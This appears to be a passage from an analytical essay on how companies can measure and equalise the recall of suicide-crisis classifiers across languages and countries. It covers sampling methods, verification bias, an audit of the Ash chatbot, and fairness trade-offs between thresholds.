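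A universal definition also protects people from local prejudice. If a community regards a wife's wish to die as ordinary complaining, a purely local definition could fail to count her as a true case.

The argument for local definitions is that a supposedly universal definition may be American. Cork and colleagues warn of the category fallacy, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman's term for assuming that a category developed in one culture is valid in another. Their example is a Sri Lankan study that compared local idioms with the standard diagnosis of depression and concluded that only some of the idioms help to detect illness. The others might describe a local form of illness that the standard diagnosis leaves out.

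This objection is stronger for depression than for suicide risk, because researchers can dispute where depression begins but not whether someone has died. A company can reasonably use one target worldwide, such as signs that the writer may want to die or try to kill themselves, and let local experts decide which words count as signs. Lyu and colleagues similarly say that using their rules in another country would require local clinicians to revise them.

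The boundary between target and signs isn't always clear. Under Lyu and colleagues' rules, "I can't take it anymore" can signal a crisis if it refers to the person's life, but not to a breakup. That distinction may fail where a broken engagement disgraces the whole family. Annotators could record separately whether a message mentions a wish to die, a plan, a breakup or family shame. The company could then apply both the universal and the local rule to the same labels to see how much its recall changes.

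## Measuring recall when true cases are rare

Even with perfect labels, a company has to choose which messages to label. Its reviewers see false alarms every day but not misses, which are in the traffic nobody reviews.

The simplest method is to label a random sample of all messages. At a base rate of 0.05%, finding 100 true cases takes about 200,000 labels. If the classifier flags 90 of the 100, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the sample grows.

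| Messages labelled | True cases expected | Interval for a measured recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 60–98% |
| 60,000 | 30 | 74–97% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 83–94% |
| 800,000 | 400 | 87–93% |

At ten seconds a message, 200,000 labels take about 560 hours, and the company needs them for every language. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general rule:

labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (base rate × standard error²)

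If cases are ten times rarer, the company needs ten times as many labels to measure recall equally precisely. Overall accuracy takes far fewer labels to measure because the base rate doesn't appear in its sample-size formula, but it barely reflects misses when cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.05%, a classifier that never flags anything misses every case and is still 99.95% accurate.

Public test sets can't make up for the shortage of true cases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined consumer health queries from six benchmarks and found that 96.4% were in English. Only 73 of the 18,707 queries mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those were forum posts.

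### Why reviewing flags can't give recall

A company that reviews 1,000 flagged messages and confirms 600 true cases learns that its classifier's precision is 60%. But recall among these messages is 100% no matter how many cases the classifier missed, because the review covers only flagged messages. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination.

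The company may hear of a few misses through complaints, news stories or lawsuits. If it counts five such misses alongside the 600 confirmed cases, its apparent recall is 99%. In a language without customer support, fewer complaints would arrive and apparent recall would be even higher.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example from cancer screening. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They biopsy only 40 of those with normal scans and find 5. Among the patients biopsied, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

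Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group up to its full size:

- If 50 of 75 biopsies find cancer, the 100 patients with abnormal scans should have about 67 cancers.
- If 5 of 40 biopsies find cancer, the 400 patients with normal scans should have about 50.
- Corrected recall is 67 ÷ (67 + 50), or 57%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than the others. A random sample of unflagged messages meets this condition, but a collection of complaints doesn't.

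Researchers often used to overlook verification bias in their own studies. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

When a study finds few misses, even the corrected figure can change a lot if the study finds slightly more or fewer. If doctors had found one cancer among the 40 normal scans instead of five, corrected recall would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

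### One miss that counts as 200

The same calculation works for a crisis classifier. Out of a million messages in one language, the classifier flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 600 true cases. The company then labels a random 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged messages and finds one true case. Each sampled message represents about 200 others, so the company estimates 200 misses:

recall = 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 75%

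One case in 5,000 gives a very imprecise estimate of the number of misses. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 1,100 misses, so recall could be from 35% to 99%. If the annotators had found a second case, the recall estimate would have dropped to 60%. They should also read each apparent miss twice, since one labelling error would wrongly add 200 misses to the estimate.

Even if the sample had contained no misses, recall could still have been as low as 50%. According to the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in n random trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 5,000 messages that is 0.06%, or about 600 misses in the unflagged traffic.

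The company would have to find more misses to get a useful interval from simple random sampling. If it labelled 125,000 unflagged messages and found 25 misses, the recall estimate would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to about 67–82%.

### Sampling by score band

Misses aren't spread evenly through the unflagged messages. A message that scores just below the threshold is more likely to be a true case than one that scores near zero, so the company can sample the higher scores more heavily and correct for this with weights. The method has three steps:

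1. Divide the unflagged messages into bands by score.
2. Label a random sample from each band.
3. Multiply the cases found in each band by its weight, the number of messages in the band divided by the number labelled.

In this example, the threshold is 0.50 and the company again labels 5,000 unflagged messages.

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Cases found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
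| 0.30–0.50 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.10–0.30 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Below 0.10 | 950,000 | 3,000 | 317 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 600 ÷ 765, or 78%. For the same work, the annotators have found 31 misses instead of one, which gives the company examples to learn from. The company also has a fairly good estimate for the top band, where the interval is about 80 to 170 misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would catch about 120 more true cases and add about 3,900 false alarms, or 32 for each extra case. At the cost ratios used earlier, that would be worthwhile for a helpline banner but not for human review.

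The bottom band still leaves recall uncertain. Finding no cases in 3,000 messages is consistent with up to 950 misses in that band, which would lower recall to 35%, no better than the lower limit from the simple sample. Reducing that upper limit to 100 misses would require labeling about 28,500 messages from the band and finding no cases. If the annotators had found one case among the 3,000, it would have counted as 317 misses and cut the estimated recall to 55%.

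Messages that use idioms the classifier doesn't detect also score in this band. Sampling just below the threshold finds people the classifier nearly flagged, but misses someone whose way of saying they want to die scores 0.02.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling for a similar problem, estimating the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score, with a small constant added so that even the lowest-scoring item can be drawn. In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

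Favouring high scores too strongly when sampling makes the estimate worse, because the few low-scoring items in the sample get very large weights. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself.

Weighted sampling can make recall estimates more precise when the classifier gives most true cases high scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Over 1,000 repetitions, sampling equally from ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. But nearly all the wage paragraphs had high scores, and a company can't assume that suicidal messages in an unfamiliar language will too.

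Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested sampling methods when scores are a poor guide to errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling in proportion to such scores was slightly less efficient than random sampling. Dividing the data into groups first and then weighting within each group was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. They warn that a severe mismatch between scores and errors can remove the gains.

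The company can also group messages by something other than the classifier's score. For example, it could pick out 10,000 low-scoring messages that contain a local idiom and have annotators who know the idiom read 1,000 of them. Each miss they found would count as 10 misses instead of 317. Another group could be the earlier unflagged messages of people whom the system flagged later. Both groups help find some misses that the score can't, but only if someone already knows the idiom or the person eventually wrote something more explicit.

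One worldwide sample is rarely enough to measure recall in each language. Pinterest can break its daily sample down by viewers' country, but if 1% of a chatbot's messages were in Swahili, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 1,000 in Swahili and probably no true cases. The company therefore has to sample each language separately. Even then, a small language may have too few cases. If users send only 100,000 messages a month in the language, about 50 of them are true cases, and the company would have to label every message sent over two months to find 100.

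### A second detector

A company can also run a second detector over the same messages and check how many of the true cases it finds were also caught by the classifier. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, for example by marking and releasing some fish and then checking what share of the next catch has marks.

If the classifier and a second detector each find 600 true cases, and 450 of those are found by both, the classifier caught 75% of the second detector's cases. That suggests its recall is 75% and there are 800 true cases in total (600 / 0.75). This calculation requires the two detectors to be independent, meaning that the second detector is just as likely to find a case the classifier missed as one it caught.

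Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

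If two crisis detectors each had a true recall of 75% and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, comparing them would give an estimated recall of 89%. Using a second detector of a different kind may make the estimate more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones, which would lower the estimate to 77%. The smaller models made many more errors, so people would have to check the cases those models found.

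The comparison may not reveal some misses. If there were another 800 cases in an idiom that neither detector recognised, the company would still calculate a recall of 75%, but the true figure would be 38%.

A different problem arises when one detector passes cases to the other. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" and say they provide no information about the total. They used lists of people in treatment, under arrest or on probation to estimate the number of problem drug users in England. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. A company would have the same problem if it used human reviewers as its second detector but showed them mainly what the classifier had flagged.

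A second detector can set an upper limit on recall without assuming that the two detectors are independent. If the classifier found 600 true cases and people confirm another 150 that it missed, there are at least 750 cases in total, so the classifier's recall is at most 80%.

Only a random sample is independent by design. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) add such a sample, which they call an "anchor stream", to records that may be unrepresentative in any way. They estimated the number of breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta by combining hospital reports with a check of 200 randomly chosen patients. Their estimate adds the known cases to a scaled-up count of those found only in the sample, much like the 600 and 200 in the earlier example.

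### The audit of Ash

The most detailed public attempt to look for missed cases in real conversations is an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked 20,000 randomly sampled conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research and who may differ from other users.

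Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can suggest crisis services, and a separate classifier can show a banner. For the audit, a language model assessed every conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed each conversation that the model flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
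| Readings that had to raise a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, conversations the classifier also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Conversations the psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| True cases the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 |
| True cases in which Ash gave no crisis resources either | 3 | 0 |

The rule became stricter in December because the September version had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing.

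The classifier missed 80 true cases, but the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In one of those 77, a user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it but the chatbot recognised it. The other three cases involved self-harm. One contained an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later.

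Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of these, so at most 536 were true cases. The whole system, including the chatbot, therefore missed at least 0.56% of the true cases in this group. The classifier alone caught at most 456 of them, a recall of 85% or less within the group.

These figures leave out any case that the judge missed. To look for such cases, clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing the judge's or classifier's results. They found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five conversations without risk. Its measured recall is therefore 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

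Stamatis and colleagues also use the rule of three to put an upper limit of 0.5% on the system's failure rate. This limit applies to all conversations, but only 1% of the sample involved risk, so a system that failed in 0.5% of all conversations would fail about half of the people at risk. They acknowledge that the limit does not estimate recall.

The same issue affects the check of conversations just below the December threshold. In September, the judge flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of its four readings, and none turned out to be a case without crisis resources. That puts an upper limit of 0.94% on the share of these conversations that are such cases, but again it doesn't limit the share of true cases that were missed.

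They also estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and about 5.5 failures, allowing for cases the judge may have missed. This assumes that the chatbot handles those cases as well as the others. If both models tend to miss the same expressions, the true number could be higher.

The audit is good evidence that the chatbot caught most of what the classifier missed, but weak evidence about cases that both models miss, and it doesn't separate results by language. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than about 10% of true cases, clinicians would need to find about 30 true cases, and the system would need to have flagged all of them. Finding that many would mean reviewing about 3,000 random conversations on Ash, or 60,000 on a general chatbot where 0.05% of conversations involve risk.

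### Comparing languages fairly

As in the earlier example of explicit and masked messages, recall can differ between languages simply because speakers of one language hint at suicidal thoughts more often than speakers of another. In this table, the classifier performs equally well in languages A and B and worse in language C. The last column shows what recall would be if 60% of the true cases in every language were explicit.

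| Language | Explicit share of true cases | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit | Overall recall | Recall at a 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 50% | 86% | 77% |
| B | 40% | 95% | 50% | 68% | 77% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% | 66% |

Applying the same mix to every language is called standardisation. To standardise, the company multiplies the recall for each kind of case by that kind's share of the chosen mix and adds the results. For language A, the standardised recall is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.77.

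The standardised figure helps engineers decide what to fix. Languages A and B both need better recognition of implicit messages. Language C's recall looks almost as good as A's before standardisation, but only because its speakers are explicit. If its younger users began to hint more, recall would fall quickly.

The raw figure shows what share of true cases the system misses, which is 32% in language B and 14% in language A. The system still misses these people even when the standardised gap is zero. A company should therefore publish both figures and use the raw one to judge whether users in different countries are equally well protected.

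Standardisation also depends on knowing the mix of explicit and implicit cases, which is hardest to measure where it matters most. Annotators and samples tend to miss implicit cases, so the company will probably overestimate both the explicit share and its raw recall. A phrase that looks like a hint in translation may also be a plain statement to native speakers.

Having few true cases makes all these comparisons imprecise. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 true cases in one language and 80 of 100 in another, the difference in recall is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 20. Dividing the cases by type makes the estimates even less precise. If 20 of the 100 cases in one language are implicit and the classifier catches 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on implicit cases is about 30% to 70%.

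### What to report for each language

Rajkomar and colleagues argue that AI benchmarks should describe their contents, as clinical trials describe their participants. For a crisis classifier, a useful report would give the following for each language:

- The definition of a true case, the unit (message, conversation or user), the dates and the version of the classifier.
- The threshold for each response tier, with precision and the false-alarm rate at that threshold.
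- The number of messages in each score band, how many of them people labelled, how they chose those messages, and how many true cases they found.
- Recall with its 95% interval, and the largest number of misses that the lowest score band could contain.
- Recall for explicit and implicit cases separately, the estimated mix, and both raw and standardised recall.
- Recall for the whole product as well as the classifier, if the chatbot can also offer help on its own.
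- Who labelled the messages, how well they know the language, and how often they agreed.
- Which users the sample left out, such as those who hadn't agreed to share their data.
- Who carried out the audit and whether they work for the company.

If a language has too few true cases for a usable confidence interval on recall, the report should list recall for that language as unknown and give the number of cases found. A worldwide average would hide the missing estimate, because most of the cases in it may be in English.

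## One threshold or several: what equal treatment requires

A company's classifier might catch 88% of real cases in one country and 77% in another. The company could close the gap by lowering its threshold in the second country, but it would then flag people there on weaker evidence than in the first. Critics could object to either choice as unequal treatment.

### Five policies

A company that wants to treat its users equally has at least five options.

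| Policy | What becomes equal | What can stay unequal |
|---|---|---|
| One raw score | The response to a given score | What the score means, recall, false alarms |
| One calibrated probability | The response to a given level of risk | Recall, false-alarm rate, precision |
| Equal recall | The chance that the system catches a real case | False alarms for each case found |
| Equal false-alarm rate | The chance that a harmless message triggers a flag | Recall, precision |
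| Equal alerts per reviewer | Reviewers' workload | The risk at which someone gets attention |

Using the same raw-score threshold for every language is the simplest policy, but it can work very differently across languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested models that act on a user's request only when their confidence score reaches a threshold. At the same threshold, they acted on a smaller share of requests in each of 50 other languages than in English. On one dataset, keeping the error rate within 5% required a threshold of 0.52 in English and between 0.44 and 0.94 in other languages. The researchers found no clear difference in calibration on that dataset, so even well-calibrated scores can leave some languages with less coverage.

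An equal false-alarm rate is the easiest of these policies to apply without labels, because the company can set each language's threshold to flag the same share of traffic, as it would to correct a pure shift in scores. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar procedure for software that detects hidden marks in AI-written text.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses something close to equal alerts per reviewer. Its REACH VET program scores patients' health records every month and flags the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. A facility with 50,000 patients would flag 50, however ill its patients are. This makes the workload predictable, but a veteran flagged at one hospital might not be flagged at another with sicker patients.

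### Why a company can't have them all

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair score might meet in two groups:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- Real cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Other cases have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the two groups have the same base rate or the prediction is perfect.

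The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of real cases, because 100 messages that each score 0.10 contain ten. Suppose one country has 2,000 real cases per million messages and another has 500. Let y be the average score of a real case and x the average score of a harmless message, and suppose both averages are the same in the two countries. Then:

998,000x + 2,000y = 2,000

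999,500x + 500y = 500

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every harmless message scores 0 and every real case scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many other solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, so a company can't avoid the conflict by requiring the conditions to hold only approximately.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for yes-or-no flags. Her starting point was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed that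 they follow from one equation:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision is the same for both groups and the base rates differ, recall or the false-alarm rate has to differ too.

In the two countries above, the odds that a message is a real case differ by a factor of four. If precision and recall were the same in both, the false-alarm rate would have to be four times as high in the country with more cases. These proofs show that a company has to choose between kinds of equality, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they aren't recommending one.

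### What equal recall would cost

Suppose each country sends a million messages, and the classifier separates real cases from harmless messages by 3 standard deviations in both. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule says to show a helpline banner when the probability of real risk is above about 0.5%. The two-curve model then gives these results:

| | Higher-risk country | Lower-risk country |
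|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Real cases | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recall | 88% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Precision | 4.7% | 3.2% |

The classifier works equally well in both countries and the company applies one probability threshold, but recall, the false-alarm rate and precision all differ between the countries. The company does treat borderline messages equally, because a message right at the threshold has a 0.5% chance of being a real case in either country.

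Raising recall to 88% in the lower-risk country would find about 58 more cases and add about 23,900 false alarms. That is roughly 410 false alarms for each additional case, twice as many as the company had decided to accept. Accepting the same number of extra false alarms in the higher-risk country would allow it to find about 82 more cases.

But the company can equalise recall in other ways. This table combines both countries, and the last column totals the errors, counting each miss as 200 false alarms.

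| Policy | Recall, higher-risk and lower-risk | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability threshold | 88% and 77% | 348 | 47,200 | 116,800 |
| Equal recall in between | 85% and 85% | 374 | 49,700 | 124,500 |
| Equal recall at the higher level | 88% and 88% | 290 | 71,000 | 129,000 |
| Equal recall at the lower level | 77% and 77% | 580 | 23,300 | 139,300 |

A single threshold between the two countries' separate ones would result in a total loss only about 7% higher than the lowest-loss policy. It would find 41 more cases in the lower-risk country and miss 67 more in the higher-risk one. The difference in base rates alone is therefore a fairly weak reason for separate thresholds, at least when the classifier distinguishes cases from non-cases equally well in both countries.

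### For and against equal recall

The main argument for equal recall is that a person in danger has the same claim to be noticed wherever they live. In the example, the system misses 23% of cases in the lower-risk country and 12% in the higher-risk one. People at risk in the lower-risk country are in just as much danger, and the system is more likely to miss them only because a smaller share of the population there is at risk.

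There is also a practical argument for equal recall, because the gap in recall depends on a cost ratio that is largely guesswork and a base rate the company can barely measure. Someone who thought a miss was 400 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 200, would find the extra false alarms almost acceptable. If missed idioms have made the base rate look too low, the cost rule will reduce recall even further. If the company committed to equal recall, it would have to look for those misses.

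However, the cost rule already gives every miss the same weight. It finds fewer people in the lower-risk country because finding each one there means disturbing more people who are not at risk.

Concern for the worst-off doesn't clearly favour equal recall either. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) measure how well off each group is by counting both the burden of the condition and the benefit of the model. By that measure, the higher-risk country is worse off before anyone builds a classifier, so prioritising the worst-off could mean spending more effort there, where recall is already higher.

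Equal recall can also come from making the system worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. In their example of cancer screening, a hospital could equalise recall by missing more cancers in men, without finding any more in women. In the table above, equalising recall at the lower level would miss 232 more people in the higher-risk country and help nobody at risk in the other.

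Finally, a company has to decide which groups to equalise. A system could have equal recall in two languages and still miss twice as many older men as young women in both. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* found limited evidence of disparities when it compared patients by race or ethnicity alone. When it combined race with gender, it found that the model for general outpatients worked better for white men than for Hispanic or white women on every measure.

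### How the response changes the answer

The gap in recall is larger for more serious responses because they require stronger evidence. This table uses the same two countries and cost ratios as the earlier examples. The last column shows the tradeoff involved in raising the lower-risk country's recall to match the other's.

| Response | A miss is as bad as | Recall, higher-risk | Recall, lower-risk | Extra false alarms per extra case |
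|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 false alarms | 88% | 77% | 410 |
| Human review | 20 false alarms | 67% | 49% | 43 |
| Emergency services | 1 false alarm | 28% | 15% | 2.3 |

In each row, equal recall requires about twice as many false alarms as the company had agreed to accept, but the rows differ in whom those false alarms affect and how. With the banner, thousands of people see a notice they don't need. With emergency services, the police or an ambulance visits about 150 people who are not at risk so that the system can find 67 more who are.

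Chouldechova distinguishes between flags that lead to a penalty, such as a longer sentence, and flags that lead to help. A banner is mostly help, so people whom the system misses have the stronger complaint, and roughly equal recall across languages and countries seems right. An emergency visit can be a penalty, especially where attempting suicide is a crime. People flagged by mistake then have the stronger complaint, so before requesting a visit the company should require the same high probability that the person is at risk everywhere, or a higher one where the police do more harm.

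Human review is harder because reviewers' time is limited, so more alerts in one language can mean fewer in another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied a similar trade-off in lung cancer screening, using records of about 480,000 people in Britain. When they allowed scans for only 3% of people, different ways of sharing out the scans changed the overall benefit by at most 0.8 units per 10,000 people, where one unit is the difference between a healthy person and an untreated patient. For the most deprived fifth of the population, the benefit varied by 4.2 units. They could therefore favour that group with little loss of benefit to everyone else. A company with too few reviewers might be able to do the same for the language it serves worst, but it would have to check its own figures.

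### A minimum instead of equality

Instead of requiring equal rates across groups, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. A company could require recall of at least 80% in every language and otherwise follow the cost rule. Lowering recall for a better-served group would not help another group reach the minimum.

In the example, the higher-risk country already meets an 80% minimum. Meeting it in the lower-risk country would add 16 detections and about 3,760 false alarms, or 236 false alarms per extra detection. That is close to the agreed rate of 200 and much lower than the 410 for full equality.

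The company still has to decide how high to set the minimum. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that people deploying a medical model, such as one for detecting cancer early, often have to agree on an acceptable overall recall. It adds that a similar process could set a limit for each group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the idea of a minimum doesn't settle which measure it should apply to. A minimum recall makes sense for showing a banner, and a minimum precision makes sense for making an emergency call.

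A minimum recall can also hide a bad classifier. If the separation in the lower-risk country were 2 instead of 3, the cost rule would give a recall of 44%. The company could still reach 80% by lowering the threshold, but it would flag 12% of all harmless messages, with about 600 false alarms for each extra case detected. Users might soon learn to ignore the banner. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) addresses a similar problem in classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people. It recommends collecting more training data when too many cases in a language go to reviewers, instead of lowering standards.

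Training the classifier to equalise errors is less promising. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises research on healthcare models in which Pfohl and colleagues found that building fairness into training typically brought no greater net benefit. They recommend training the model normally and adjusting thresholds afterwards.

### Language is not country or culture

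Separate thresholds require the company to put each user in a group, but groups based on language and country overlap. A Spanish speaker could be in Madrid, Bogotá or Los Angeles, and a user in Nairobi might write in English, Swahili or both.

Part of the answer is to use language and location for different purposes. Language affects how the classifier scores a message, so the correction for a shift in scores should depend on the language of the text. Helplines, laws and police behaviour depend on where the user is. If a Filipino nurse in Riyadh writes in Tagalog, the company should use its Tagalog correction and show her a service she can reach from Saudi Arabia.

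Base rates are harder to handle because they vary with language, country, age and product. If a company sets thresholds by country, a user who travels from a lower-risk country to a higher-risk one becomes easier to flag when she arrives, although nothing about her has changed. Since adjusting for base rates brings only a modest gain and national estimates are poor, a company should probably have strong evidence before treating identical text differently in two countries.

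Culture is even harder to observe. The company would have to guess it from a name, a location or past conversations, which would be intrusive and often wrong. It seems better to let the classifier use what a person says about their family, faith or situation than to set a different threshold for everyone with a certain background.

Many people also mix languages within a message. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* warns that separate thresholds depend on language-identification software, which works less well for languages with little data. For a banner, the company could apply the threshold for each plausible language and show the banner if the message passes any of them. That would add false alarms, but someone who switches from Tagalog to English mid-sentence wouldn't miss the banner just because the software misidentified the language.

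### Small languages and partial pooling

In a small language, the company may have only a handful of true cases. If the classifier catches 6 of 10, measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. A company that reset its threshold after every such result would mostly be reacting to chance.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with small groups of patients. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that recall for Black patients was 0% in some tests. But in one set of patients, only one Black patient had attempted suicide, so recall could only have been 0% or 100%.

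Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each language's own figure and using one figure for all of them. A simple version is:

pooled recall = (cases caught + k × average recall) ÷ (cases + k)

Here k is the number of cases that the average counts for. Suppose average recall across languages is 80% and k is 20. A language with 6 of 10 cases caught has a measured recall of 60%, but its estimate is 73%. A language with 240 of 400 caught has the same measured recall, but its estimate is 61%, because its 400 cases far outweigh the 20 that the average counts for. The right k depends on how much true recall varies between languages. A value of 20 suits languages whose true recall typically differs from the average by about 9 percentage points.

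Pooling can make a neglected language's recall look closer to average than it is. Small languages often have the least training data, so their recall is likely to be below average. The company can reduce this problem by pooling each language with related languages, or with others that have similar amounts of training data, instead of with English.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried a similar idea by building a separate diabetes model for each ethnic group. Because some groups were small, they also trained each model on patients from other groups, giving more weight to those who most resembled the patients in the model's own group. These models did about as well as a single model that included ethnicity.

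Pooling doesn't prove that a language meets a minimum recall. Even if the classifier caught all 10 cases, true recall could be as low as 69%, so the company couldn't be confident that it was above 80%. Until the company has more cases, it should use the pooled figure only as a working estimate for setting the threshold.

### What health systems have done

Hospitals that predict suicide from health records have already faced unequal recall. Yates Coley and colleagues examined nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits at seven American health systems and built two models to predict suicide within 90 days. Both worked well for patients overall. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that the 5% of visits one model flagged as highest risk included nearly half of the suicides among white patients, but only about 7% of those among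 Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

A single threshold had produced very unequal recall, but separate thresholds would not have fixed the problem. The model's AUC was 0.83 for white patients and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the two-curve model, catching half of the suicides at an AUC of 0.60 would require flagging about 36% of visits. The researchers suggest that American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health care and get fewer diagnoses, so their records contain less evidence of risk. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents.

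Those models were not in clinical use. Kaiser Permanente's Washington region audited the organization's own model, which predicts suicide attempts, in the same way and found no racial or ethnic disparities.

A later test in Northern California gave less clear results. *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity* (Papini, Hsin and colleagues, 2023) used records from about 255,000 patients. According to Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023), the AUC was 0.85 overall and varied little between groups. But at a specificity of 95%, recall ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The group with the lowest recall also had the highest rate of attempts, 19.3 per 1,000 visits. A company that compared only the AUC across its languages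 could miss a gap like this.

Some researchers now test a model in a new population before anyone uses it there. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) did this with the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*. They expected two published models to perform worse than in the populations where they were developed. For predicting suicide attempts within 90 days, one model had an AUC of 0.68, barely better than the existing screening at 0.66, but the other reached 0.81. Both models had worked elsewhere, so only a local test could show which one to use.

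The VA changed the information that its REACH VET model uses. An investigation in 2024 found that the model gave weight to being a white man but did not include military sexual trauma or intimate partner violence, which raise suicide risk among women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that a new version added both factors and removed race and ethnicity. McCarthy says this version was introduced in June 2025.

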